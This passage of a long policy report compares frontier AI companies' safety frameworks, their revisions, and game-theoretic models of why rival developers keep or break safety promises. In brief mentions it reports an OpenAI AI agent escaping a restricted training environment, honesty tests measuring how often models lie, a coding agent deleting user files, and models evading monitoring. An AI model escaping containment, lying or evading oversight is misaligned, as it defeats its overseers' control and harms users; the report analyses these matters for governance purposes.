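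| Safeguards | A plan for Anthropic, beside stricter recommendations for the whole industry | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Security and deployment measures for each level |
| Final decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse it | Internal governance body |
| Outside review | Compulsory if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions | At the company's discretion | No outside body can block a release |
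| Promise to hold back | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on what rivals are doing | Halt at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No broad release until the governance body approves a safety case |

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so the finding that delayed Astra would not have crossed any limit in it. Anthropic does restrict dangerous cyber abilities in other ways, and it describes the policy as only one part of its approach to safety. Each company chooses which dangers its framework covers, so a model can count as Critical under one framework while another has no category for the same ability.

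The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent new biological weapons, it recommends protection that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat, roughly the fourth of five security levels on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. Unusually for a company, it admits that it may not meet the standard it recommends. The admission doesn't make Anthropic's models safer, but the recommendations show legislators what an experienced developer thinks a law should require.

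Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without additional safeguards. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some domains, according to an update to its announcement of the previous version (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, called this and a stronger security standard improvements, but found the new governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind considers some of its security measures fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

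In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and not to release one that posed a high risk. But it assessed how far a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability might not count if people could already get it elsewhere. xAI's framework, published the same year, relied more on numerical targets, such as that a model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. That target is easy to check, but a model that lies 49% of the time on the test would meet it.

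### What the companies have revised

Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions of its safety framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Several early changes loosened the rules after experience with them. The first version required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level specified, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and made it a trigger for further tests instead. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

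A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to assess. It decided that its current security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Its explanation was reasonable, since a would-be bioterrorist is more likely to trick a public model than to recruit one of the few employees able to steal it. But that was presumably as true before the release was imminent, so the timing suggests Anthropic changed the rule when it became inconvenient.

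OpenAI made its most controversial revision in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the new version focuses more sharply on the risks that matter most and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the new version also allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. The reasoning was that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger for everyone and leave OpenAI's own safeguards less able to reduce it.

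OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that loosening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The public acknowledgement is the most valuable condition because outsiders could see whether it had happened, whereas OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others. OpenAI did not use the clause to justify releasing Astra, and instead defended the release by pointing to its safeguards.

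OpenAI's release rule changed less than Fortune's (2025) comparison suggests. Fortune noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a model with dangerous abilities could already qualify for release if OpenAI thought it had contained them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time, makes a more substantial criticism. It calls the new structure more sensible but "not much of a commitment", since OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

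The 2025 version also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk. OpenAI said it would address political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. Harmful manipulation reappears among the risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026. It explains how the company meets Californian and European rules, which can require a company to address a risk it has dropped from its own policy.

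Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its commitment to pause training. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the most significant update to the policy so far. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Even then, the company had reserved the right to lower its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

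Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

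Anthropic replaced its old promise to delay with two narrower ones, both about models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay as needed to match their safety. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor has not contained the risk.

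### Learning from evidence or giving way to rivals

The best argument for letting companies revise their own rules is that nobody yet knows what good rules are. If California had written Anthropic's 2023 policy into law, the company might still be running quarterly tests that its own staff considered too rushed to be useful. OpenAI tightened its research security within weeks of finding a problem, and few legislatures could have acted so quickly.

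This argument supports changes based on new evidence about a danger or a safeguard. Anthropic's 2024 revisions fit that description fairly well. OpenAI's clause about rivals and Anthropic's rewrite do not, because both responded to what other companies might do rather than to any finding that the dangerous models were safer than the companies had thought.

Anthropic is right that pausing alone might achieve little if a careless rival carried on. But a second dangerous model still adds some risk, since it gives thieves another set of weights to steal and criminals another service to try. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if each one loosens its safeguards because it expects the others to, all of them can end up with weaker protection than any of them wanted.

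Some critics still preferred the new policy to a promise that Anthropic might not have kept. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but thought saying so openly showed more integrity than silently breaking them later. That seems right as a judgment of Anthropic's honesty, but anyone who had counted on the pause for protection was still worse off.

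Anthropic soon revised the new policy's threshold for automated AI research, in April 2026 and again in July. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and that AI's help might only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The explanation is plausible, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross as the company approached it.

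In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a figure above two as plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold.

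Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that Anthropic said in its filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, believed Anthropic had already met it. Later in November, Anthropic said it met the threshold.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have needed specified safeguards, and Anthropic would have had to stop if it could not provide them. Anthropic had removed that obligation about nine months before it acknowledged crossing a similar threshold. This is strong evidence that a promise a company can rewrite is weakest when it is about to become burdensome. Anthropic might have had the safeguards ready, however, so this does not show that it would have had to stop.

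On 30 November, however, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers improved. If a new model advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it in research on improving later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay.

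Anthropic's six-week delay is long, as Amodei pointed out, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can evidently show restraint without having promised it. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide whether it has made enough progress by January. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and in the same essay he asked Congress to make such steps a legal requirement.

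Companies could make their promises firmer and still keep most of the benefits of flexibility. Under its policy, Anthropic can publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. If a looser rule took effect only after several months' notice, or did not apply to models already in training, the company could still correct mistakes but could not easily relax a rule to fit a particular release.

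### Late reports, disputed wording and outside grades

The best-known departures from the frameworks and related promises concern the last step, publication. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said it did not need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card about six weeks later. An adviser to xAI told critics that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not yet see the results.

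In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI treated the model as High risk for cybersecurity. It denied breaking the law and said the protections were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

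Google's and OpenAI's replies all depended on the interpretation of a term such as "experimental", "frontier" or "autonomy", and each company had a large say in what its own terms meant. Some of their interpretations may have been correct, but an outsider who disagreed had nobody to appeal to, at least before SB 53 gave California a role in enforcing the frameworks.

Independent groups have given the frameworks low scores. In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%, so copying one another would not fix most of the problems.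 Almost none of the companies had clearly specified when they would pause development.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, used a broader method in December 2025. Eight experts graded companies' conduct and public statements as well as their frameworks, using 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. These grades depend partly on what the graders value, and the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. SaferAI's scores are easier to check, because anyone can compare the criteria with the published text, but a company can score well on them without following its framework. Both assessments came before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

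## Why competing developers keep or break safety promises

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their rivals' behaviour as a reason for loosening their safety policies. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to judge that reason. Even a developer that wants everyone to be careful can gain by breaking a safety promise, and a few numbers are enough to work out when.

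### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have promised to keep the same safeguards, which cost each of them 3. The numbers in this example are invented, and the units might be hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that cuts its safeguards while its rival keeps them can release sooner, and takes 4 of market value from the rival. Each developer that cuts also adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost each of them 60, for example through lawsuits and emergency restrictions on the whole industry. Every cut therefore costs each developer 3 on average (5% of 60).

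The table gives one developer's average result, compared with what it would have if both kept their promises.

| | Rival keeps its safeguards | Rival cuts its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps its safeguards | 0 | −7 |
| Developer cuts its safeguards | +4 | −3 |

If the rival keeps its promise, a developer that cuts safeguards saves 3, gains 4 in market value and adds 3 in expected accident costs, for a net gain of 4. If the rival cuts, a developer that keeps its promise loses 4 in market value and 3 in accident costs, ending at −7. If it cuts too, it regains the 4, and the 3 it saves on safeguards covers the extra accident risk, so it ends at −3. Cutting is therefore better by 4 whatever the rival does. If both developers reason this way, both end at −3, when both could have had 0 by keeping their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

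A developer is tempted to cut safeguards only because doing so would win customers from its rival. With no competitor, it would gain nothing by cutting them, because the 3 it saved would equal its own expected accident costs. A company that owned both developers would keep the safeguards, since a cut would save it 3 and cost it 6. So the developers can break their promises without being reckless or wrong about the risk.

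The result depends on the size of the accident. If an accident cost each developer more than 140, cutting would add more than 7 in expected costs. That is more than a developer could save and win combined, so both would keep their promises without any help. A developer that races anyway must think an accident would be survivable, or that its own cuts raise the risk by much less than 5 percentage points. The game also leaves out the public's losses. Counting them would make the outcome in which both developers cut look worse, but it wouldn't change what the developers choose.

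A penalty can make keeping the promise the better choice, whatever the rival does, if a developer that breaks the promise expects to pay more than 4. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the fine must exceed 8 if inspectors detect half of all breaches, and 40 if they detect one in ten. When the penalty is high enough, both developers keep the promise and neither pays a fine. Each ends at 0 instead of −3, and so has a selfish reason to want the penalty.

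### Repeating the game

Real developers compete again with each new generation of models, so a rival can respond to a broken promise. Suppose each developer keeps its safeguards until the other cuts theirs, and then cuts its own permanently. A developer that breaks its promise then gains 4 in the first round and loses 3 in every later round.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the developer cares about later rounds. Economists measure this with a discount factor, written δ, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth today. The developer keeps its promise if the 4 it could gain is no more than the discounted value of all the later losses:

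4 ≤ 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³ + … = 3δ / (1 − δ)

This holds when δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. Even a company that values next year's profits at only 60% of this year's would meet this condition, so a few developers that expect to compete for many years could keep their promises without any law. This is probably the best theoretical argument for self-regulation. Its drawback is that the honest developer punishes a dangerous act by doing the same dangerous thing itself.

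Secrecy makes promises harder to sustain. If a breach stays hidden for two rounds, the cheat gains 4 in each round before the losses begin. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 4/7, so δ must be at least 0.76. If it stays hidden for four rounds, the minimum rises to about 0.87. Many of frontier developers' promises concern training, internal use and the security of model weights, and rivals can't normally observe these.

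Competition also gives developers a reason to be secretive. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate when developers are competing, but removing the evidence makes it harder for rivals to tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even a rival that saw all of it might miss a real breach or punish Anthropic for one that never happened.

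The chance of a decisive lead also weakens promises, because a breach can be punished only if there is a next round. Suppose a company values next year's profits at 90% of this year's but thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will win the race before then. Its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, just below the 0.57 needed to make keeping the promise worthwhile. If breaches stay hidden for two rounds, a 16% chance that the race will end is enough to make the company break its promise.

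A larger prize also makes breaking a promise more tempting. If cutting safeguards raised a developer's chance of winning a lasting lead worth 100 by five percentage points, the temptation would rise from 4 to 9. The penalty would have to exceed 9, and the required discount factor would be 0.75 even if every breach were immediately visible. Developers increasingly expect AI to automate AI research, which could produce such a lead. Promises that hold fairly well in an ordinary market may therefore fail when the most dangerous models are close to being built.

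### Models of racing and of promising

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a one-round race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the care the winner took. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0.

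In a model of an AI race where teams know each other's skill, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the runner-up divided by the teams' enmity. An enmity of 1 means that losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would do better by cutting its own care and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's level of care is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's care falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Extra teams can also raise the danger, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill.

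Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases when teams know more about one another's capabilities. This is consistent with the repeated game, in which secrecy makes promises fail, because the two involve different information. The teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are and have no promises to keep, whereas a developer in the repeated game learns whether its rival has kept a promise. Ideally, an inspector would reveal a developer's conduct without revealing its capabilities. That would be difficult under an agreement to limit capabilities, because evidence that a developer has obeyed is also evidence of how strong its models are.

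*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers that can make promises and race over many rounds for a large prize. A developer can pay for precautions, or skip them to move faster and risk a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained. In the main examples, skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster. At that speed, the two developers together do better with precautions when the risk of disaster for a developer that always skips them exceeds about 33%. Without further incentives, however, competing developers take precautions only when that risk exceeds about 78%. Between those figures, they face a dilemma like the one in the worked game.

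Punishing every developer that skips precautions can solve the dilemma, but it also discourages risk-taking below 33%, where Han and colleagues consider it beneficial. They therefore let each developer choose whether to commit to safety. If both commit and one cheats, the other developer or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to commit isn't punished, but it can't exploit careful rivals, because most developers willing to commit skip precautions when racing against it.

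Han and colleagues then modelled a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing best. Open risk-taking became dominant when the risk was low, and safe development did so across most of the range where it was desirable. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made commitments and broke them.

The title of their paper suggests more support for voluntary pledges than the model provides. Developers in the model can choose not to commit, but those who commit accept a penalty for breaking their word. None of the three joint pledges to governments contains such a penalty, so the model is better evidence for opt-in rules than for voluntary pledges. The model also counts only the developers' own payoffs. Taking a 30% risk of disaster is "collectively preferred" because only the developer taking the risk can lose anything. If a disaster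 could kill members of the public, the range in which punishment does harm would shrink, and for the worst dangers it might disappear.

The prospect of a law can also work as a penalty. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models this for pollution. In the model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for regulation, and if they do, the two sides lobby over how strict it should be. Firms can prevent a campaign by cleaning up just enough that it would not be worth its cost. For example, if citizens could spend 2 to win a law worth 6 to them, firms would need to offer voluntary measures worth about 4. If organising cost 5, measures worth 1 would be enough.

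Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found in US data that firms reduced toxic chemical releases more when the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. They showed that voluntary action can leave firms and citizens better off, because firms face lighter requirements and citizens don't have to campaign. This works less well for frontier AI because a developer can rewrite a safety policy in a day, while a factory that has installed a filter will probably keep it after campaigning stops.

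The threat of US regulation has recently grown. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) cites a finding that 80% of US adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if progress slows. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The threat is still limited, because the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, according to Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor interviewed by Stanton. Within about a month of the midterm elections, the companies accepted their first deadlines under the 2026 Accord, and Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals. The timing fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to avoid government regulation, but the year's hacking incidents gave them reason to act anyway.

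### Customers, staff, investors and insurers

Other people can penalize a developer that cuts its safeguards. To deter it in the worked game, their combined penalties would have to lower its payoff by more than 4 on average, counting the breaches they never notice.

Customers are the least likely to hold developers to their safety promises. They notice when a coding agent deletes their files, and they will leave a supplier whose agent does. But safeguards against biological weapons mostly protect other people, and a customer who never triggers them can't tell whether they work. Customers may also choose a model for its cost, as the legal AI firm Harvey did when it rebuilt its product on a Chinese open-weight model. Thomas argues that a careful developer loses customers because it releases later. Amodei believes that customers sometimes reward good practices, but gives no example.

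Anthropic's theory of a "Race to the Top" is that its responsible practices will attract talented people and force competitors to copy those practices. When a recruit joins because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This is plausible, because a small number of researchers are extremely valuable and they can see things that customers can't. But Amodei runs Anthropic, so the account favors his own company, and he doesn't name the practices. A competitor might copy a publication policy to win a recruit and still refuse to delay a model by three months. Thomas, by contrast, cites several prominent resignations over safety as a sign that competitive pressure is winning out over safety.

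Thomas also expects a developer that falls behind to lose the investors whose money it needs for computing power. But when Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next training run, its shares rose about 8% in early trading, to $98.85, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. They had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. The rise suggests that a leading company can announce a delay of at least six weeks without frightening its shareholders. It doesn't show that investors like delays, because it covers only one morning's trading and Amodei proposed new rules for Anthropic's competitors on the same day.

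Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a direct reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Thomas shows the limits of this with nuclear and cyber insurance. Private insurers of American nuclear plants offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and the government provides a further tier because insurers struggle to cover catastrophes. Cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and have succeeded in the past several years mainly by requiring basic measures such as prompt software updates. Insurers might therefore stop a developer from leaving a test system connected to the internet. They are less likely to know whether a new model can hide its intentions, and a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little reason to buy enough cover.

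### What developers asked for in 2026

If developers are in something like the worked game, they should want limits that bind their rivals as well as themselves. Many of them said so in 2026. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (reported in Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). It later reached 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI.

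The signatories said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In the game's terms, they wanted a way to detect breaches to be in place before they decided on a promise. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that laboratories should start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

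White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei called on the industry in September to slow down, and that other major developers backed him. Parekh writes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Their agreement is weak evidence that they would slow down, because developers can voice support without changing what they do. A developer that planned to honour a joint slowdown would support it, but so would one that hoped to carry on while its rivals slowed down.

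Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that these warnings should end the debate about whether government should act, because industries do not usually lobby for their own regulation. That goes too far. A company might also ask for rules in the hope of regulatory capture, so developers' requests are less informative than what they have given up.

In September an AI agent at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment, and the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models. It described the pause as having "a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Parekh reports that Anthropic is delaying its next model and moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. These actions are hard to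 explain if the companies care only about beating each other. They also show that the game's simple prediction, that every developer cuts safety, is too pessimistic for at least some developers some of the time.

Amodei's legislative plan of 30 November would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Stanton sets out its five principles:

- A developer would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
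- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or further training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

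These proposals fit the game closely. Testing and resident evaluators would make breaches easier to detect, the power to block a model would be a heavy penalty, and the waiting period would make a runaway lead less likely. Amodei argues that a single company's defection could endanger the public even if most of the others behaved safely. The problem in the game is somewhat different, because there competition eventually leads a careful developer to give up its safeguards.

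Parekh notes that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, but that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap gives a rough idea of how much more restraint a willing developer would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic may later lengthen its wait or drop the steps.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their proposal on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Constantin points out that the proposal does not set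 a level for that limit, name anyone to check compliance, or specify a consequence for breaking the agreement. The proposal contains the promise that begins the worked game, but none of the conditions that would make developers keep it.

### Choosing a yardstick

Developers who share a limit need a common way to measure it. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. Lower scores on either measure mean better predictions. Developers take these measurements after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text.

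Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in November. He acknowledged that they showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

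Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) praises loss as a research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored 137, lower than o3.

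OpenAI's history suggests that a limit on loss could leave much of a developer's progress unrestricted. Mowshowitz reads the published scores as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If regulators had frozen loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could therefore have made nearly all the progress between the two models without breaking the rule. A limit would restrict more now, because the scores have improved sharply since GPT-5.2.

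Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its score by altering its training set-up or the format of the test. Each company uses its own code to measure loss, so outsiders can compare how fast the scores improve but not the scores themselves. This brings back the problem of hidden breaches, because a company could publish its score on time and still conceal how far it had advanced.

If a rule limited pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic also warned that laboratories could use the time they spent waiting at the limit to develop better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

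Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of these than one number. But more measures leave more room to argue about whether anyone has crossed a limit, as the dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research showed. Kaplan's criticisms are strong reasons not to rely on loss alone, but weaker reasons to do without it, because it is already available and two competitors have now published it.

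### Competition law

The simplest way out of the worked game would be a contract in which both developers agree to keep their safeguards, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to delay their products looks much like one. European law has a similar prohibition but exempts some agreements that improve products or technology and share the benefits with consumers.

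A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' defence of a professional rule that stopped them from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress had chosen competition and an industry could not overrule that choice. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they agreed to slow down because competition was making their products dangerous.

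The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. They can often defend a common method of testing for biological risks, since each company remains free to decide when to release a model. A joint promise to wait 90 days would be harder to defend. Pachocki's suggestion that each laboratory adopt limits individually is probably safer than a signed agreement, but rivals that publicly invite one another to hold back might attract legal scrutiny. US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers therefore have a legal reason to ask Congress for a slowdown instead of arranging one themselves, so their requests for legislation aren't evidence that they tried to cooperate and failed.

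Competition also benefits the public. The worked game treats the 4 of market value as a transfer from one developer to the other, but customers switch because they want the better model. An agreement that removes the temptation to cut safeguards also removes some of the pressure to improve products and lower prices. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

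A legislature can make this trade-off openly. Thomas points out that FINRA, which sets rules for more than 3,000 competing US brokerage firms, can coordinate their standards without antitrust liability because Congress put the arrangement into law. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved partway towards this position. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that the two companies argued in September for industry-led standards developed alongside government oversight, with more coordination on the pace of development. Such government involvement may make an antitrust challenge less likely, but it does not give companies the protection of a statute.

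### Rivals abroad

The usual objection to all these proposals is that American rules would not bind Chinese developers. In the worked game, this is like adding a third player who is exempt from the penalty. The two American companies might keep their safeguards, lose market value to the third player, and still face the accident risk it creates.

According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If the waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, each wait would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and developers would have to wait again with each much more capable model. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could continue other research during the wait. Still, a few waits could plausibly eliminate the lead if nothing slowed the Chinese developers.

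Amodei takes the objection seriously. He opposes stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Stanton reports that he would instead combine domestic rules with measures to slow China down. The United States would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect model weights and research secrets. It would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If these measures worked, American developers could wait without falling behind. But the government would have to succeed at several difficult tasks at once, and a delay would be damaging if export controls proved weaker than expected.

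The objection is stronger for some risks than others. Slowing down while a rival continues could be a serious mistake if the main danger is that whoever finishes first will dominate everyone else. But if the main danger is an accident, American restraint still helps, because each developer that cuts its safeguards adds to the risk. China would also suffer from a loss of control over AI, and Baird argues that this gives it its own reasons to make an agreement. The July letter's signatories asked for an international effort for the same reason. However, governments could secretly break such an agreement, just as companies can secretly break promises to each other, and governments would have even more reason to keep inspectors out.

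## Industry bodies that police their own members

Competing AI developers struggle to keep safety promises partly because they can't see what their rivals are doing, and partly because punishing a rival usually means taking the same risks. A body that inspected all of them and could penalise those that broke their promises would help with both problems. Other industries have set up such bodies, usually after losing the public's trust. Nash, who studied American trade associations, found that they imposed environmental codes only in industries that people thought untrustworthy, inherently unsafe or lacking in self-control.

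The results have varied widely, depending on what each body could find out and what it could do about a member that performed badly.

| | Who takes part | What the body examines | Who sees the result | What happens to a poor performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemicals, in the 1990s) | Members of the main trade association | Each company's assessment of itself | The association | Offers of help |
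| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Every operator of a US nuclear plant | How staff run the plant, during visits | The plant's managers, other chief executives and the industry's insurer | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance and, rarely, a report to the regulator |
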